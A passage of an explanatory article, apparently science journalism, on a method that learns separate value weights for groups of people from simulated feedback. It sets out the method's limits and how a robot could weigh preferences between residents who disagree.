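The researchers had created five sets of weights, and the new method found four or five groups of firefighters. It also learned the meaning of most values more accurately. But fewer than half of the groups' policies were among the best available trade-offs, although most came close.

All the "people" were programs, 15 in one task and 28 in the other. Each initially gave 100 answers about its overall preferences and 100 more about each value, which few residents would be willing to do. The researchers also gave every program the same definition of each value, so the tests couldn't show what happens when people disagree about what "safe" means. Someone whose values fit none of the groups still gets the nearest group's weights.

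Separate weights also don't determine what the robot should do when one trip affects people from different groups. If an indifferent resident orders coffee and the shortest route passes a careful resident's laptop, the robot has to weigh one resident's preferences against the other's. Tan and colleagues argue against counting everyone equally in such cases and suggest giving more say to the people the harm would affect most. Here that would be the laptop's owner, who may never have given the robot feedback.
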